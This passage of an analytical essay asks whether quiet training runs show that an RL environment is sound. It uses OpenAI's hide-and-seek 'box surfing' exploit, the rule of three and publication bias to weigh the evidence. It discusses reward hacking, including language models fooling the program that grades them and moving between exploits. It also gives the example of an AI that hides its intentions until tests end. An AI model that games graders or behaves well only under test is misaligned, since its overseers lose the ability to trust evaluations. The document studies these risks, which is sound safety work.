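In Garrabrant's first example of failure, the designers expect the AI to do a task in a certain way, but a smarter version finds a disastrous way they hadn't thought of. In the second, they add restrictions so that the best way to reach the goal also has a side effect they like, but a more capable version finds a way around the restrictions. Box surfing resembles the first example, except that it wasn't disastrous.

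He was writing about AI systems, but the idea carries over easily to training environments. An environment that is robust to scaling up would stay sound under any amount of optimization for reward.

Garrabrant's test is to imagine that the AI maximised whatever it is optimising. MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, which he wrote with Abram Demski, cites his post alongside Yudkowsky's article "Omnipotence Test for AI Safety". In hide-and-seek, a perfect seeker would have a hider in view at all 144 steps of the main phase. A designer could therefore ask how a seeker might see into a closed fort, and would soon list getting above the walls. Asking how a seeker could move around there leads towards box surfing. The test needs no training run, but its usefulness depends on how complete the designer's list of possibilities is.

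Garrabrant also discusses scaling down, where a system fails because some part of it is too weak. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* finds this less worrying, because people can measure whether a component is much stronger than it needs to be. Nobody can run the corresponding test for scaling up, because the more capable agent doesn't exist yet.

Garrabrant thinks robustness to scale is very difficult, and that people may have to rely on systems without it and take care not to push them too far. For a training environment, any claim of soundness would then need a stated limit, such as "no exploit found in 100 million episodes with a network of this size".

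Arbital's *Context disaster* compares observations of a weak AI to random draws from one barrel, and the behaviour of a stronger AI to a draw from another. Draws from the first barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from it, provided that all the draws are independent and follow the same distribution. They support no such guarantee about the second barrel, though they can still be informative if the barrels are similar.

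One reason the barrels might differ is what Arbital calls "more options, more problems". Let Π be the set of policies that an agent is able to find, and best(Π) the one among them with the highest reward. The problem arises when

best(Π early) is acceptable, but best(Π late) is not

The reward is the same in both cases, and only the set of options has grown. The seekers' early options included carrying a ramp to the fort, and their later ones included riding a box there. The comparison is loose because Arbital discusses AI systems that turn from beneficial to harmful, and because the formula assumes that an agent picks the best option it can find, whereas the seekers needed 270 million games to find theirs.

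Alignment researchers call a related failure extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. A measure may track the goal behind it well under weak optimisation. Stronger optimisation can reach unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal, and earlier cases may show no sign of this.

People have also had this dispute about language models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that some critics dismissed older fears about AI goals because chatbots behaved mildly. *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development, replied that this was temporary, because early models could answer prompts but couldn't carry out complex tasks. That argument concerns the models' goals, so box surfing is at most an analogy for it.

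### Which steps hide-and-seek supports

A single example is enough to prove the first premise, that latent exploits exist. Surfing is one, because it was possible throughout the time before any agent did it.

The main run directly supports one part of the second premise, that further training changes what agents do. The evidence for the other part, about stronger agents, is indirect. Runs with small batches or a restricted value function stopped before the stage at which surfing becomes useful, which suggests that weaker learners reach fewer behaviours. But these runs differed in how the agents learned, and none of them compared weak and strong agents against the same opponents. The controlled studies of network size are better evidence about stronger agents.

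For the third statement, hide-and-seek provides one counterexample to the rule that a quiet run proves soundness, but few people would defend that rule. Whether a quiet run is only weak evidence of soundness depends on how likely a hidden exploit would have been to appear during the run.

### The rule of three

Doctors have a similar problem when an operation has not yet caused a certain complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula to surgeons. If an event has probability p in each trial, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

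p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

so after n trials without the event, 3 ÷ n is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate. The approximation works for n above about 30.

Suppose that no seeker surfed in the first 110 million episodes. The upper limit on the rate of surfing is then 3 in 110 million episodes, or about one in 37 million. At that rate, the next 270 million episodes would contain about seven surfs, so the limit would not rule out a late discovery even if the seekers had stopped learning.

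The seekers were still learning, so each episode t had its own surfing rate, p(t). A quiet run then limits only the total:

p(1) + p(2) + … + p(n) ≤ 3

Most of that total could belong to the last few million episodes. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The seekers can likewise be divided by stage of training, since they learned to use ramps after about 100 million episodes and hiders learned to lock the ramps after about 110 million.

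| Seekers | Episodes without a surf | Upper limit on the rate | Surfs this allows in the next 270 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seekers so far | 110 million | 1 in 37 million | 7 |
| Those able to climb | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 81 |
| Those able to climb, facing locked ramps | hardly any | none | no limit |

The seekers that eventually surfed belong to the last row. At 110 million episodes, the quiet run contained almost no data about them.

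The number n must also count only episodes in which someone would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers that when a study reports no cases of an effect, they should ask how thoroughly it looked for the effect, how many patients it followed, and for how long. Baker's team doesn't report counting surfs. If the researchers had watched 1,000 randomly chosen games and seen none, the upper limit on the rate of surfing would have been 3 in 1,000 games.

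3 ÷ n is also an upper limit, not an estimate, and the real rate may be far lower or zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such cautious limits in later decisions can lead to bad ones. They recommend starting from a prior, a probability distribution describing what is already known about the rate, and then updating it.

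The choice of prior matters a great deal. If every surfing rate is equally probable at the start, the chance of at least one surf in the next 270 million episodes, after 110 million without any, is

1 − 110 ÷ (110 + 270) ≈ 71 per cent

Jeffreys' prior, another standard prior that assumes little knowledge, gives about 46 per cent. If experience with similar environments counts as a billion quiet episodes, the first calculation becomes 1 − 1,110 ÷ 1,380, or about 20 per cent. All three figures assume that the agents stay the same, so none of them is a forecast for agents that are still learning.

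### Early tests and hidden exploits

Early testing finds exploits, starting with the ones that agents stumble on most often, and designers can repair these before the main run. Engineers test bridges and aircraft on the same principle. The philosopher John Danaher made a similar point about dangerous AI, that rigorous tests in a constrained setting should show whether an AI is safe before anyone releases it. Arbital quotes this as the "safety test objection."

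Suppose, for illustration, that an environment is equally likely to be sound or to contain one exploit, and that someone would notice the exploit's first use. If q is the probability that the exploit, if there is one, would go unused during the test, then after a test in which no one sees an exploit used, the probability that the environment is sound is 1 ÷ (1 + q).

| How often agents would use the exploit | Chance it stays unused for 110 million episodes | Probability of soundness after a quiet test |
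|---|---|---|
| 1 episode in 10 million | 0.002% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 33% | 75% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 90% | 53% |
| Never, until the agents or their opponents change | 100% | 50% |

The objection is right about the exploits at the top of the table. If the tested agents could easily have found an exploit, not seeing it in the test is excellent evidence that the environment doesn't allow it. Not seeing it is no evidence if the exploit needs a skill those agents lack. Statement 3 is therefore too broad. A better version would say that the absence of exploits so far is only weak evidence against exploits that the agents tested so far were unlikely to use.

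*Context disaster* also discusses Danaher's further worry that if good behaviour in tests can't rule out bad behaviour later, perhaps no amount of evidence could. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday can't show whether he is honest, because he would hand them over just as an honest person would.

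That answer applies to an AI that deliberately hides its intentions. The seekers hadn't found surfing yet and weren't hiding anything, so people could have got evidence from other tests, such as placing a seeker on a box and making it move.

Arbital also limits the argument to situations where there is a specific reason to think the later cases differ, which helps with Danaher's worry. The bare possibility of change isn't a good reason for suspicion, since logic can't guarantee that electrons will have the same mass next year, yet nobody doubts it. Hide-and-seek had two specific reasons, because the seekers had just learned to climb and the hiders had just changed their defence. If a team stops training and uses the finished agents in the same environment against the same opponents, those reasons no longer apply, and a long record without exploits becomes much better evidence.

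### Well-tested systems and bounded games

OpenAI had built its arena recently, and few people outside the team had examined it. A system that thousands of people have used for years should have fewer faults, so judging such a system by a research simulator seems unfair. The calculation with a billion quiet episodes shows how a long quiet record can lower the expected risk.

But a record of use without known exploits is good evidence only if the users could have found the exploit. Decades of human play did not bring the scoring bug in *Q\*bert* to its developers' attention, but an evolved program found it. A billion games by people are therefore weaker evidence that an environment is sound than a billion games by agents as strong as the ones about to train. An environment's maturity is a good reason to expect fewer faults, but many teams train agents in environments they have only just written.

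Baker and his colleagues also had a reason for expecting no more than the six strategies they found. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, they call the space of strategies "inherently bounded."

This argument is better than counting quiet episodes because it is based on the rules. A seeker that can't move any object can't ride one, however capable it is. A proof of that kind would fully answer statement 4, but it is hard to know that the list of possibilities is complete. The same team had misjudged that twice, with ramp defence and in the food protection game.

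The claim also applies only to the environment "as is". Baker's team found that trained agents could cope with slightly more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had met in training, which shows some robustness in the policies but doesn't extend the argument about the rules. Someone who adds a new kind of object to the arena has to work through the possibilities again.

### How often late exploits happen

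Several objections are much stronger against a claim about frequency than against the claim that late exploits can happen.

People write about surprising results, so box surfing appeared in the press around the world, while a team whose agents behaved normally for 500 million games has little to report. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 environments have a late exploit and the builders of 15 of those 20 publish it. Of the teams behind the other 980, one in 50 reports that it looked for exploits and found none, which makes about 20 reports. A reader of the literature would find late exploits in 15 of 35 environments, or 43 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent.

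Medical researchers face the same problem. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* points out that when a study doesn't mention a side effect, it is often unclear whether the effect was absent or unreported. It therefore uses only studies that reported on the effect in question. This approach would work if the decision to report didn't depend on what was found, but in the example above, using only the 35 teams that reported gives the wrong answer.

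More complete reporting would help. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 per cent of people say they have had no burglary with one where only 10 per cent answer, and they all say the same. The first city's answers are much stronger evidence that burglary is rare. Similarly, teams could commit before a training run to publishing what they find, even if they find no exploits.

This bias can't undermine the first premise, because one real case is enough, however people heard about it. The bias also doesn't always exaggerate how common exploits are, since some go unreported or unnoticed.

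The small number of runs is a separate weakness. OpenAI's main result rests on three random seeds, meaning three training runs that differed only in their random choices. If all three surfed, the 95 per cent lower limit on the chance p that another run would do so comes from

p³ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.37

Three successes would thus support a rate of at least 37 per cent, but only for runs of the same game with the same settings. As evidence of how many environments contain a late exploit, the three runs count as one observation, which people selected because it was surprising.

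Competition may make the hide-and-seek case even less typical. Surfing became useful because the hiders locked the ramps. A single agent training in a fixed environment has no opponent to change its problem, so it might find a good strategy and keep it.

A single learner's circumstances can also change, because its own progress gives it new skills and changes which actions earn reward. Ofria's organisms took time to get past a fixed test, and some of Lyu's language models moved from one exploit to a second without an opponent. So the second premise doesn't depend on competition. The timing and frequency of late exploits may well depend on it, so results from self-play are a poor basis for estimating either in single-agent training. Competition could have effects in both directions, since an opponent can make one exploit worthwhile and block another.

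### How much harm they do

Box surfing hurt nobody, the hiders learned to stop it, and OpenAI published it as a highlight of the project. One could take this as a sign that competitive training corrects its own faults and that late exploits are a curiosity.

The hiders had a reason to respond because hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one team gains the other loses. That incentive isn't always enough to stop an exploit. When hiders ran away with a box, the seekers lost points at every step, but OpenAI still had to add a penalty to keep the hiders in the arena. In many other environments, such as when a language model fools the program that grades its answers, there is no opponent who loses by the exploit and could learn a defence against it.

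The hiders' defence of locking every box protected their score, but it did not further the experiment's aim of producing skills that might carry over to the physical world, because the attack it guarded against is possible only in a faulty simulator.

How much damage an exploit does depends on what people want from the trained agents and on how soon they notice it. A late exploit can be easier to recover from. If a team keeps saved copies and spots an exploit at 380 million of 500 million episodes, it can return to an earlier copy and lose only the last quarter of the run. But the longer a run has looked sound, the less closely people are likely to watch it, and an exploit that nobody notices ends up in the finished agent. Hide-and-seek is weak evidence about the size of that risk, because the researchers were looking for new behaviour throughout and nobody used the agents for anything else.
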